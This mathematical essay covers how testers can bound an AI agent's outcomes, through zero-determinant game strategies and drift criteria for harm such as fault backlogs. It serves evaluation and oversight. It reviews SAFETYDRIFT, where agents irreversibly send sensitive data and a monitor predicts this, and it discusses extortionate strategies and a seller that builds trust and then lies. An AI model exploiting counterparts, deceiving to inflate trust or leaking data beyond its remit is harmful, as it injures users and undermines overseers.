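The baseline O lies between 1 and 3. Extortionate strategies have O = 1 and χ above 1. *Generous* strategies have O = 3 and χ above 1, so whenever the players fall short of full cooperation, the agent bears the larger loss. Tit-for-tat has χ = 1. As χ grows without limit the strategy becomes an *equalizer*, which holds the counterpart's payoff at O whatever the counterpart does. The ranges below follow from the identity and the requirement that the shares add up to 1:

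| Strategy | Four probabilities | Relation enforced | Counterpart earns | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Equal payoffs | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Extortionate | (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | Agent's surplus over 1 is three times the counterpart's | 1 to 1.91 | 1 to 3.73 |
| Generous | (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | Agent's shortfall from 3 is twice the counterpart's | 1.89 to 3 | 0.78 to 3 |
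| Equalizer | (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) | Counterpart earns 2 | 2 | 0.75 to 3.67 |

The equalizer is the only case in the table where the agent's strategy alone is enough to forecast a payoff exactly, and that payoff is the counterpart's. Press and Dyson show that an agent can't fix its own payoff this way. The only candidate strategy is (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats its first move forever and doesn't fix the agent's payoff.

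With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Chen and colleagues' general equation for the family reduces to p₄ = 1 − 3p₁ + 2p₂ + 2p₃. All four strategies in the table satisfy it. Generous tit-for-tat, (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3), doesn't, because its p₄ is 1/3 and the right side comes to 2/3. So despite the similar name, it isn't a generous zero-determinant strategy in this game.

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call extortionate strategies algebraically rigid and offer a method for detecting extortion. Probabilities estimated from data will almost never satisfy the equation exactly, so it helps to know how far the payoffs can deviate when it holds only approximately.

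The multiplier in the table of weights, 26 for the extortionate example, limits how much errors in the probabilities can affect the relation between the payoffs. If each probability is off by at most 0.01, Akin's identity is off by at most 0.01, and the relation by at most 26 times that, or 0.26. The multiplier also limits how far the relation can be from holding after a given number of rounds. By Ueda's theorem, the expected total of the last row never exceeds 26 in size, so after 1,000 rounds its expected average is within 0.026 of zero. The average in a single match also varies by chance. For tit-for-tat the multiplier is 5, so neither player can ever be more than 5 points ahead in total.

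Two strategies that enforce the same relation can have very different multipliers. The equalizer in the table has a multiplier of 3. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) studies another equalizer, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which also holds the counterpart at 2 but has a multiplier of 100. If its last probability were actually 0.02 rather than 0.01, a counterpart that always defects would earn 2.6 instead of 2.

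### Partners and rivals

Few strategies fix an exact relation between the two players' payoffs, but many limit what a counterpart can gain by departing from full cooperation. Akin works out which memory-one strategies impose such a limit.

Suppose the agent always cooperates after mutual cooperation, so p₁ = 1. Compared with the 3 points of full cooperation, the counterpart gains 2 in a CD round, when only the agent cooperates. It loses 3 in a DC round and 2 in a DD round. Its long-run payoff is therefore 3 + 2v₂ − 3v₃ − 2v₄. With p₁ = 1, the identity becomes (1 − p₂)v₂ = p₃v₃ + p₄v₄, which lets us remove v₂:

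(1 − p₂) × (counterpart's payoff − 3) = [2p₃ − 3(1 − p₂)]v₃ + [2p₄ − 2(1 − p₂)]v₄.

The counterpart can't earn more than 3 if neither bracket is positive. This gives Akin's two inequalities for these payoffs:

- p₃ ≤ (3/2)(1 − p₂)
- p₄ ≤ 1 − p₂

They exclude the strategy that only repeats its own move. When both inequalities are strict, the counterpart gets 3 only if DC and DD both disappear in the long run, and then CD disappears as well, leaving only full cooperation. Akin calls such strategies *good*. If either inequality holds only as an equality, a counterpart still can't get more than 3, but it can get 3 while leaving the agent with less.

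For generous tit-for-tat with forgiveness q, p₂ and p₄ both equal q and p₃ is 1. The first inequality requires q ≤ 1/3 and the second q ≤ 1/2, the same thresholds as in the last section. For the strategy to be good, q must be strictly below 1/3, because at exactly 1/3 an alternating counterpart still averages 3 while the agent's average falls to 2.17.

Win-stay, lose-shift is also on the boundary, because p₄ = 1 and p₂ = 0. A counterpart that always defects against it earns 3, the same as it would from mutual cooperation, while the agent earns 0.5.

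A tester can check whether a strategy with p₁ = 1 and p₂ below 1 is good by running matches against two counterparts instead of measuring probabilities. One counterpart always defects, and the other defects after mutual cooperation and cooperates after any other outcome. Akin proves that if the strategy isn't good, at least one of these counterparts will earn 3 or more while the agent earns less than 3.

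Game theorists now usually describe these limits in terms of partners and rivals. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) reviews the distinction. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) defines a *partner* strategy as one where players who all use it cooperate indefinitely if nobody makes errors, and no single player gains by switching to another strategy. Memory-one strategies that open with cooperation and satisfy Akin's inequalities are partners. A *rival* strategy, such as always-defect or the extortionate strategy, ensures that the agent never earns less than its counterpart in the long run.

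A partner strategy caps the counterpart's payoff at 3 but lets the counterpart earn more than the agent, whereas a rival strategy prevents the counterpart from earning more than the agent without fixing how much either earns. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are both partners and rivals if nobody makes errors, a combination that *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* calls friendly rivalry. Having both properties in error-free play does not guarantee a good result once errors occur, as the earlier calculations for both strategies showed.

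Hübner and colleagues prove that partner strategies exist in every two-player social dilemma, including games that eventually end and games in which players sometimes misperceive each other's moves. They prove this by constructing equalizers, which are strategies that give the other player the same payoff however that player acts.

Nowak says in *Partners and Rivals in Direct Reciprocity*, a news item from Harvard's biology department, that of all strategies "a very small subset of them are either partners or rivals". The agent with (0.95, 0.20) from the last section is not a partner, because it sometimes defects after mutual cooperation, and it is not a rival, because always-defect earns more than it does when the two meet. Analysing an agent like this requires a more general method.

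### Eleven calculations for the whole range

A graph of the agent's payoff against the counterpart's has one point for every counterpart, and these points together form the agent's *feasible region*. For a zero-determinant strategy the region is a line segment, but for most strategies it has some width.

McAvoy and Nowak (2019), in *Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games*, prove that if all four of an agent's probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, this region is the convex hull of at most 11 points (the area inside a rubber band stretched around them). The points come from 11 specific counterparts that never randomise, and these counterparts are the same for every agent and every set of payoffs.

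The proof depends on a fact about changing one probability at a time. Take a counterpart, and vary only its chance of cooperating after CC. Long-run play divides into stretches, each starting with a CC round and ending just before the next one. The counterpart's move after CC determines which of two kinds of stretch follows, and the probability affects only how often each kind occurs. The long-run payoffs are therefore a weighted average of the payoffs in the two kinds of stretch. As the probability goes from 0 to 1, the point moves along a straight line between the two extremes. (It doesn't move at a steady speed, because the stretches differ in length.)

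The same argument applies to the counterpart's other three probabilities, so any memory-one counterpart's point is a weighted average of points from the 16 counterparts whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. Only 11 of these are needed, because the other five add nothing. For example, a counterpart that cooperates only after mutual cooperation defects forever once the agent defects, so in the long run it duplicates always-defect.

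Counterparts with longer memories can't reach any other points, by the memory argument in the last section. Finding the payoff limits therefore takes 11 calculations, none of which requires a match, instead of a search over infinitely many counterparts. In an example McAvoy and Nowak plot, six of the points are corners and five lie inside. The corners differ between agents and games, however, and McAvoy and Nowak note that dropping any of the 11 points would make the result false for some agents and games.

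The region is even simpler for a reactive agent. For the agent with (0.95, 0.20), it is a triangle whose corners are the payoffs from the three patterns in the last section. With the counterpart's payoff first, these are (2.85, 3.10) when the counterpart always cooperates, (2.70, 2.33) when it alternates and (1.80, 0.80) when it always defects.

A forecaster can learn more from this triangle than from the highest and lowest payoffs alone. If a counterpart averages 2.50, for instance, the agent must average between 1.99 and 2.33. The triangle is narrow and slopes upwards, so a counterpart that gets a much higher payoff for itself will also raise the agent's.

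The agent that ignores its counterpart and cooperates at random 77.3% of the time confines the payoffs (counterpart's first) to a downward-sloping line from (2.32, 3.45) to (4.09, 0.23). The agent loses almost two points for every point the counterpart gains. It does not satisfy the equation for zero-determinant strategies, so that equation can identify only some of the agents that impose a line.

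### Discounting, changing environments and other targets

These results apply to long-run averages in a game that never changes. With discounting, the opening moves have a lasting effect on the average. If a tit-for-tat agent meets always-defect, it loses the first round by 5 points and then earns the same as its counterpart in every later round. When each round counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the agent's discounted average is 0.05 points lower than its counterpart's.

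Dimou and McAvoy (2025) prove in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* that no strategy can guarantee equal payoffs in the discounted Prisoner's Dilemma. Other payoff relations can still be enforced if future payoffs carry enough weight, and they give a formula for the smallest discount factor that works. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can check whether a proposed relation is enforceable and construct a strategy for it in a reasonable time.

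The targets can also be nonlinear. A designer can assign any number to each pair of moves, and there are known conditions under which an agent can force the expected average of those numbers to be zero. More memory does not let an agent enforce more relations. If any strategy can enforce a relation, an agent can also enforce it by choosing between two fixed responses, using only the counterpart's last move and its own previous probability of cooperating.

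A designer may need only to confine the two payoffs to a region with straight edges, not to fix an exact relation between them. *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (2026) describes this approach and considers how people could keep a robot's payoff below their own.

In deployment, payoffs may change from round to round. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) extends zero-determinant strategies to games that move between several states, each with its own payoffs. The paper's condition generalises Akin's identity. If the players' payoffs in one round depart from the target relation, the agent's later moves must make up for it on average, and the game may pass through several states before a correction takes effect.

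They also show that an agent can learn such a strategy. They paired a learning agent with 100 random opponents in succession and trained it to reduce departures from equal payoffs. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's feasible region was initially wide, which left it open to exploitation, but training shrank the region almost to the line of equal payoffs. The agent had roughly rediscovered tit-for-tat. The method worked similarly in a two-state game in which players decide whether to pick up each other's coins.

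The finite test is harder to use in larger games. McAvoy and colleagues prove that memory-one counterparts are still enough to map the region of possible payoffs for a memory-one agent in these games, but the number of deterministic memory-one counterparts grows exponentially with the size of the game. They call the full calculation impractical for most games. Dimou and McAvoy likewise know of no simple way to find the region outside special cases, such as two-action games without discounting. An auditor of an agent with dozens of possible actions could probably check one proposed payoff limit, but not map the whole region.

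### Will such strategies stay in use?

Adami and Hintze object that zero-determinant strategies don't last in an evolving population, where successful strategies spread. Their equalizer beats win-stay, lose-shift in every direct match, by about 2.45 to 2. But two equalizers earn 2 each when they meet, while two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each. A common strategy mostly meets itself, and in their model win-stay, lose-shift drives the equalizer to extinction from every starting mixture they tried. Simulations with 1,024 individuals gave the same result.

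Extortioners do even worse against each other. If each player's surplus above 1 must be three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, so each player earns 1. Adami and Hintze find that zero-determinant players can avoid this by recognising and cooperating with each other. They expect this advantage to be short-lived, since opponents would evolve to counteract the recognition.

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) accept this verdict on extortion but reject it for the family as a whole. They study the donation game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player cooperates by giving up some payoff to give the other player a larger benefit. Two generous players cooperate fully with each other, so becoming common doesn't hurt them. Under weak selection, where payoffs have only a small effect on which strategies spread, no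 other strategy has a selective advantage over a generous one that isn't too generous. In a large population, a generous strategy meets this condition if the agent's shortfall from the full-cooperation payoff is at most about twice its counterpart's. When populations could evolve any memory-one strategy, they spent over 100 times longer near the generous strategies that meet this condition than chance would predict, except when the populations were very small.

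The reply is convincing for generous strategies. For a forecaster, though, the dispute is about which policies will stay in use, while the payoff limits hold for as long as an agent keeps its policy. An extortionate agent that its owner will replace next month still gets a surplus three times its counterpart's until then, apart from a small allowance for the finite number of rounds.

### From a bound to a point forecast

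A feasible region shows which payoffs are possible, but not how likely each one is. For tit-for-tat, it includes every equal pair from 1, the payoff for constant mutual defection, to 3, the payoff for full cooperation. The limit is exact, but it can't be used to predict whether the relationship will go well.

We can make a point forecast by assuming that the counterpart will find the behaviour that gives it the highest payoff. For the extortionate example, the forecast is 3.73 for the agent and 1.91 for the counterpart. Press and Dyson tested this assumption with an extortion factor of 5 and a counterpart that made small changes to improve its own payoff. In all ten runs they plot, with different rules for the size of the changes, the players reached the predicted payoffs of 3.94 and 1.59. Press and Dyson have numerical evidence but no proof that this always happens.

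Even if a counterpart maximises its own payoff, the agent's payoff may remain uncertain. Against win-stay, lose-shift, a counterpart earns 3 whether it always cooperates or always defects, but the agent earns 3 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A counterpart may also choose not to maximise its payoff. Someone who realises that they face an extortioner can defect, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope that the agent will change its strategy. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with less.

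Laboratory evidence from people fits this distinction. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer programs that used extortionate or generous strategies. Both kinds of program enforced their payoff relations, but the payoff levels were less predictable. When the games were long enough and the subjects knew that they faced a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. In those games, more than half of the extortionate programs, but not all, averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation, even though the same kind of limit applied to every one.

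## Expected one-step change as a test of whether harm stays bounded

Payoff limits apply to a game with a fixed payoff table, and many harms don't fit one. A coding agent may leave behind a growing backlog of faults, a purchasing agent may run up a debt, and an assistant may use up its users' trust. In such cases a tester can measure how much the quantity changes on average in one step, given its present value. Probabilists call this expected change the *drift*. (AI researchers also use the word for a gradual change in a model's behaviour, which is a different thing.)

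### A backlog of faults

Suppose that at each step a coding agent adds a fault with probability 0.30, removes one with probability 0.35, and otherwise leaves the number of faults unchanged. When there is at least one fault, the drift is 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05. With no faults there is nothing to remove, so the drift is +0.30.

In the long run, the backlog rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls from n + 1 to n. So 0.30 times the share of time at n equals 0.35 times the share at n + 1, which makes the share at n + 1 equal to 6/7 of the share at n. The agent has no faults 1/7 of the time, and the average backlog is 0.30 / (0.35 − 0.30) = 6.

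If the two probabilities are swapped, the drift is +0.05 and the backlog grows by about 500 faults in 10,000 steps, give or take 80. If both are 0.325, the drift is zero. The backlog then keeps returning to zero, but its average still grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

| Adds a fault | Removes a fault | Drift | Average backlog after 10,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
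| 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | about 64 | about 640 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | +0.05 | about 500 | about 50,000 |

*On some random walk problems* (Lo, 2017) gives the standard names for the three cases. A chain is *positive recurrent* if it is certain to return to its starting state and the average return time is finite, *null recurrent* if it is certain to return but the average time is infinite, and *transient* if it may never return.

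### Foster's criterion

The long-run shares have a simple pattern here, but usually they don't. *Stochastic matching model on the general graphical structures* (2021) calls solving for them "a too-often hopeless enterprise" outside a few textbook cases. A criterion due to the statistician Gordon Foster avoids the problem. Take a Markov chain with countably many states, in which every state can eventually lead to every other, and let V assign each state a number that is never negative. Suppose there is a finite set F of states and a fixed ε > 0 such that

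E[V(next state) | present state x] ≤ V(x) − ε for every x outside F,

and the expected next value is finite inside F. Then the chain is positive recurrent and has a stationary distribution.

For the agent with drift −0.05, V is the number of faults, F contains only the state with no faults, and ε is 0.05.

The reason is that V starts at V(x), falls by at least ε a step on average while the chain is outside F, and can't go below zero. The chain therefore takes at most V(x)/ε steps on average to return to F. With 60 faults, for instance, the agent needs 60/0.05 = 1,200 steps on average to clear them all.

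Harm is "bounded" here only in the fairly weak sense that the backlog settles into a fixed distribution. The backlog will still pass 50, 100 or any other number of faults if the agent runs for long enough. A forecaster can predict how often it will be that large, because the share of time with at least b faults is (6/7)^b. For example, there are 30 or more faults about 1% of the time.

### Choosing a Lyapunov function

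Mathematicians call V a *Lyapunov function*, after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who used similar functions to show that differential equations are stable. *Stochastic Methods in Variational Inequalities* (2023) compares V to energy. If the energy falls on average everywhere except in a small set of states, the chain keeps coming back to low-energy states.

The test can fail when V is the harm itself, even if the harm is under control. Suppose we measure harm by the number of open faults, and a major fault arrives with probability 0.1 at each step. If any major fault is open, the agent splits one into two minor faults with probability 0.3. If only minor faults are open, it removes one with probability 0.6. While a major fault is open, the total number of faults rises by 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 a step on average, so a tester tracking the total might conclude that the agent is losing control.

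If V counts each major fault as four minor ones, breaking up a major fault lowers V by 2. The drift of V is then 4 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.2 while a major fault is open, and 4 × 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.2 when only minor faults are open, so Foster's criterion holds and the backlog is stable. The weight is four because a major fault takes the agent four times as long to clear completely as a minor one. The work or money needed to put everything right is often a good first choice for V.

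According to *Self-similar scaling limits of Markov chains on the positive integers* (2014), Foster also proved the converse, that every positive recurrent chain of this kind has some V that passes. Failing with one V is therefore no evidence that harm will grow without limit. To show that it will, a tester needs a separate argument, such as evidence that the drift stays above a positive number.

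Different choices of V also answer different questions. For the single-type backlog, let V be the square of the number of faults, x². Adding a fault raises x² by 2x + 1 and removing one lowers it by 2x − 1, so with at least one fault the expected change is

0.30(2x + 1) − 0.35(2x − 1) = 0.65 − 0.1x.

In the long run the average change in x² must be zero, so the average of 0.1x is at most 0.65 and the average backlog is at most 6.5. The exact average, 6, is lower because x² rises by only 0.30 on average when there are no faults. *Rarest-First with Probabilistic-Mode-Suppression* (2022) states the general rule for continuous time: if the drift of V is at most −f + g, the long-run average of f is at most that of g.

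The cap is the mean squared change per step divided by twice the size of the drift. *Bounds Implied by Drift and Applications* (Hajek, 2015) proves John Kingman's very similar 1962 bound, which uses the variance instead of the mean square and gives 6.475 here.

The drift alone therefore does not determine the average backlog. An agent that adds a fault with probability 0.05 and removes one with probability 0.10 also has a drift of −0.05, but averages one fault instead of six.

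### How many steps it takes to measure the drift

The change in one step is +1, −1 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.80. An average over n steps has a standard error of 0.80/√n, and 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. To get within 0.05, a tester needs

n ≈ (1.96 × 0.805 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,000 steps.

The test counts only steps that start with at least one fault, so it needs about 1,160 steps in all. Even then, the result may be inconclusive. If the true drift is −0.05, a test of this size has only a 50% chance of ruling out a drift of zero. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 2,700 steps.

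The average backlog is even harder to estimate. If the tester knows that the agent adds a fault with probability 0.30, but knows only that the drift is between −0.10 and 0, the average backlog could be as low as 3 faults or it could grow without limit.

A large sample may also come from the wrong states. Foster's criterion requires the drift to be negative at large backlogs, which a test that starts from a clean project hardly ever reaches. Suppose existing faults cause new ones, so that with x faults the chance of adding another is 0.30 + 0.001x. The drift is then negative below 50 faults and positive above. This agent would typically look stable for tens of thousands of steps before its backlog passed 50 and kept growing. Interest-bearing debt behaves similarly. With interest of 1% a step and net repayments averaging 5 a step, debt shrinks on average below 500 and grows above it.

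A tester can deal with this by starting some runs with a large backlog or debt and measuring the drift there. Hidden conditions that change the drift are harder to deal with.

### Rare, large changes

Now consider an agent that adds one fault at every step and never fixes them individually. Occasionally it rebuilds the whole project instead, which clears the backlog. With x faults, the chance of a rebuild is 1.05/(x + 1), so the drift is

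1 × (1 − 1.05/(x + 1)) − x × 1.05/(x + 1) = 1 − 1.05 = −0.05.

The drift is the same as before at every backlog above zero. Foster's criterion applies and a stationary distribution exists, but its mean is infinite. In the long run, this agent has at least 1,000 faults in about 65% of steps.

The example is a version of one in Pemantle and Rosenthal (1998), *Moment conditions for a sequence with negative drift to be uniformly bounded*. The downward part of the drift comes entirely from rebuilds, which are very rare when the backlog is large. A tester who watched 100 steps at a backlog of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of seeing only increases and so estimating the drift at +1.

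They also prove that such cases are excluded if, above some level, the drift is at most a fixed negative number, and the average of |change|^p stays below a fixed limit for some p greater than 2. The expected value of the quantity then stays below a fixed limit at all times. This can fail when p = 2. The rebuilding agent's mean squared change is roughly proportional to the backlog and so has no fixed limit.

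The theorem doesn't require a Markov chain, so it is more useful for deployed agents than Foster's criterion. The drift may depend on the whole past, as long as it stays below a fixed negative number whatever the past was. Pemantle and Rosenthal were motivated by a computer network in which an adversary can add traffic almost at will, subject to a limit on the average load. A counterpart who tries to make an agent's backlog grow is in much the same position as that adversary. It is difficult for a tester to show that the limit on drift holds against every such counterpart.

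A stricter limit on jumps gives a stronger conclusion. Hajek, in *Hitting-time and occupation-time bounds implied by drift analysis with applications*, assumes that large changes are exponentially rare. More precisely, there are constants η > 0, ρ < 1 and D such that at or above some level a, the expected value of e^(η × change) is at most ρ, and below a, the expected value of e^(η(next value − a)) is at most D. If the quantity starts at or below a, then at any later time

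P(value ≥ b) ≤ D e^(−η(b − a)) / (1 − ρ).

The bound on the chance of a very large value thus falls exponentially with its size. The true chance for the first fault-adding agent also falls exponentially, tenfold for every 15 extra faults. But the bound is very cautious. With the best choice of η, the bound on the chance of 100 or more faults is about 0.1%, while the true chance is about 0.00002%. An auditor could use the bound to show that a backlog is safe, but not to estimate how large it will be.

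### When the drift fades

Sometimes the drift shrinks towards zero as the quantity grows, so no fixed ε works. The sign of the drift may then give the wrong answer. In 1960 John Lamperti found that the outcome depends on how the drift compares with the size of the random changes. Write μ(x) for the drift at x and v(x) for the mean squared change. Abramov (2025), in *Some Notes on Lamperti's Recurrence of Stochastic Sequences*, gives the result for a quantity that is never negative and keeps reaching new highs, with a limit on jumps slightly stronger than a bounded mean square:

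- If 2x μ(x) ≤ v(x) for large x, apart from a remainder that vanishes fast enough, the quantity keeps returning to some bounded range.
- If 2x μ(x) ≥ θ v(x) for some θ greater than 1 and all large x, it escapes to infinity.

The inequality comes from using the logarithm as a Lyapunov function. For large x, the expected change in ln x is approximately

μ(x)/x − v(x)/(2x²) = [2x μ(x) − v(x)] / (2x²).

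A fall in x changes ln x more than a rise of the same size, so randomness tends to lower ln x. If the upward drift in x is too weak to offset this, ln x falls on average and x comes back down. The drift of x² is 2x μ(x) + v(x), which gives a second boundary, below which Foster's criterion applies.

| 2x μ(x) for large x | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below −v(x) by a fixed margin | Returns in a finite average time, with a stationary distribution |
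| Between −v(x) and v(x) | Always returns, but the average wait is infinite |
| Above v(x) by a fixed proportion | Escapes |

Suppose the agent changes its backlog with probability 0.65 per step, as before, but the chance of adding a fault now exceeds the chance of removing one by c/x, where x is the backlog. Then v is 0.65, and the boundary between returning to zero and growing without limit is c = 0.325. With c = 0.2 the backlog always returns to zero eventually, although its drift is positive everywhere, while with c = 0.5 it grows without limit. At a backlog of 100 the two drifts are +0.002 and +0.005, and it would take about a million steps at that backlog to tell them apart reliably. A tester therefore couldn't realistically determine which side of the boundary an agent is on. It would be more sensible to treat any drift that can't be distinguished from zero as a warning.

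If the drift is positive and fades to zero more slowly than 1/x, the quantity is certain to grow without limit, but more slowly than in proportion to time. *Rate of escape and central limit theorem for the supercritical Lamperti problem* (Menshikov and Wade, 2010) shows that if the drift is close to a/x^β for large x, with β between 0 and 1, the quantity after t steps is about (a(1 + β)t)^(1/(1+β)). A drift of 0.5/√x therefore gives about 380 faults after 10,000 steps and about 8,000 after a million. A constant drift of 0.05 would give about 500 and 50,000 after the same numbers of steps.

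Jumps can also be so variable that v(x) is infinite. *Markov chains with heavy-tailed increments and asymptotically zero drift* (Georgiou, Menshikov and colleagues, 2018) studies the case where the chance of an upward jump larger than y is about c/y^α, with α between 1 and 2. The critical drift then fades like 1/x^(α − 1), more slowly than in Lamperti's case. For α = 1.5 and a drift of b/√x, the quantity keeps returning if b is below πc and escapes if b is above it. The quantity can keep returning despite a larger positive drift because rare, enormous jumps account for much of the average change, so most of the time it rises less than its drift suggests.

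### Irreversible failures

An agent that deletes the only copy of a database or sends confidential records to a stranger can't undo the damage. Such a failure is an *absorbing state*, meaning a state that the chain never leaves. If the chance of absorption at each step is always at least some fixed positive number, the agent is certain to fail eventually, so predicting that it will fail doesn't help us judge how safe it is. The useful forecast is when it will fail. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 at every step, the average time to failure is 10,000 steps, and the probability of failing within the first 1,000 is 9.5%.

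Even with some risk at every step, an agent may never fail if that risk doesn't stay above a fixed positive number. For example, if the chance of failure at step n is 1/(n + 1)², the agent has a 50% chance of never failing.

When the risk depends on the agent's state, the average time to failure from state i satisfies

t(i) = 1 + Σ p(i, j) t(j),

where p(i, j) is the probability of moving from i to j and the sum runs over the states where the agent hasn't yet failed. A tester can estimate the probabilities from transcripts and solve for the times.

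In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built such a model for safety violations. They wrote 40 office and programming tasks in four categories and ran each several times with an agent based on Claude Sonnet in a simulated environment, which gave 357 transcripts. At each step they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. They then used a set of rules to assign one of five risk levels from these records. The highest level, a violation, means the agent had read sensitive data and used the network in a way that could not be undone.

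The table gives their estimated transition probabilities. The last column follows from them by the equation above:

| Present level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated | Average steps to violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 11 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 14 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 14 |

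Every agent in this model eventually commits a violation if nobody supervises it, largely because the levels are defined so that they never fall. The model also has no state for a finished task, although the tasks took only about eight steps on average. Adding one would change the forecast considerably. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of failing and a 9% chance of finishing at each step would fail before finishing in only 10% of tasks.

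The table also averages over kinds of task that differ widely, so its figures don't describe any one of them. The agent committed a violation in all 100 research and communication transcripts and in 80 of 100 data-handling transcripts, but in only 4 of 90 system administration transcripts and 2 of 67 debugging transcripts. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In the two technical categories, the chance was below 5% from any level. Some of the violations may not be real, because the labels depend on which tools the agent used, so an email would count even if its sensitive parts had been removed.

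Dhodapkar and Pishori tested their Markov assumption, that the next level depends only on the present one, and a chi-squared test rejected it. Predictions of the next level were right 75.3% of the time using one past level, 81.6% using two and 83.6% using three. Some of this dependence on earlier levels may come from mixing different kinds of task, since an agent's past levels indicate which kind it is working on.

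They kept the simpler model because a version with two past levels gave identical results in the model's main use, raising an alarm before a violation. With separate probabilities for each category, their monitor caught 94.7% of violations in 72 test transcripts, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe transcripts.

However, the task category may account for most of the predictive accuracy. Over the full set of transcripts, a rule that flags every communication and data-handling task at the start would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe transcripts (12%). So the results are good evidence that the task category predicts violations, but weak evidence that the chain improves the prediction.

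### Where the drift is zero

Some quantities, such as a trust score between 0 and 1, are always bounded, so the interesting question is where they settle. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models a seller whose public score r changes only when a product is bad. If the seller admits the fault, r moves a small fraction of the way towards 1. If the seller lies and is caught, r moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. An undetected lie leaves r unchanged.

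Suppose the seller lies about a share u of bad products and the chance of detection is γ. The drift is then proportional to

(1 − u)(1 − r) − uγr,

which is zero at r* = (1 − u) / (1 − u + γu). Below this point the score rises on average, and above it the score falls. A seller who lies half the time, with a 30% chance of detection, ends up with an average score of 0.5/0.65 = 0.77. A buyer who reads the score as the seller's rate of honesty overestimates it by 27 percentage points.

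u and γ are enough to predict the long-run average score of any seller who lies at a constant rate. The share of bad products and the size of each adjustment affect only how fast the score approaches that average and how much it fluctuates.

The expected one-step change isn't enough to predict outcomes other than whether harm stays bounded. Arcaklioglu and Eksin simulated three sellers whose scores all settle near 0.77. Each update moves a score 5% of the way. One seller lies at a constant rate. Another lies more as its score rises. The third is always honest below a cutoff and always lies about bad products above it.

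| Seller | Median periods to come within 0.03 of 0.77, from 0.1 | Standard deviation of the score once settled |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 103 | 0.068 |
| Lies more as the score rises | 67 | 0.056 |
| Cutoff | 35 | 0.015 |

The score can also have more than one resting point. If a seller always lies when its score is below the cutoff and is always honest when it is above, a low score will move towards 0 and a high score towards 1, so the forecast depends on the starting score.

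In this model, the Markov assumption holds by construction for all of these sellers, because quality and detection are independent from one period to the next. Arcaklioglu and Eksin test their formulas only in simulations of the same model, so the agreement they find doesn't show that real scores behave this way. They also consider a seller who builds the score up to one level and then exploits it until it falls to a lower level. Between the two levels, a forecaster can't tell from the score alone whether the seller is currently honest, and so needs to know the seller's phase as well.

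Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, looked for a resting point in real model behaviour. They measured how far a model's next-word predictions moved from those of GPT-4.1, their reference for staying on task. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are the same. In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules while the user made increasingly conflicting requests. In another, models played customers in τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline conversations.

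The divergence fluctuated without any sustained rise. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the τ-bench conversations lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% for the three models tested. They also raised the models' scores from an AI judge, from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. A model can therefore be stable at a mediocre level of performance, as these were without reminders.

To estimate the resting point, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next, a + bD, where D is the present divergence. The fitted drift is zero at −a/b. They interpret a negative slope b as a force that pulls the divergence back:

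| Model | Condition | Slope b | Estimated resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | No reminders | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | Reminders | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | No reminders | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Reminders | −2.44 | 17.6 |

A slope of −1 can arise without any such force. If the divergence at each turn were drawn independently with a fixed mean m, the expected next value would be m whatever the current value D, so the expected change would be m − D, which has a slope of exactly −1 in D.

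A slope of −2.44 is stranger, because it implies that a deviation from the resting point changes sign and grows by 44% at every turn. The most likely explanation is a lack of data. The paper's rank correlations are all multiples of 1/28, which is what seven data points would give, and eight turns contain seven changes.

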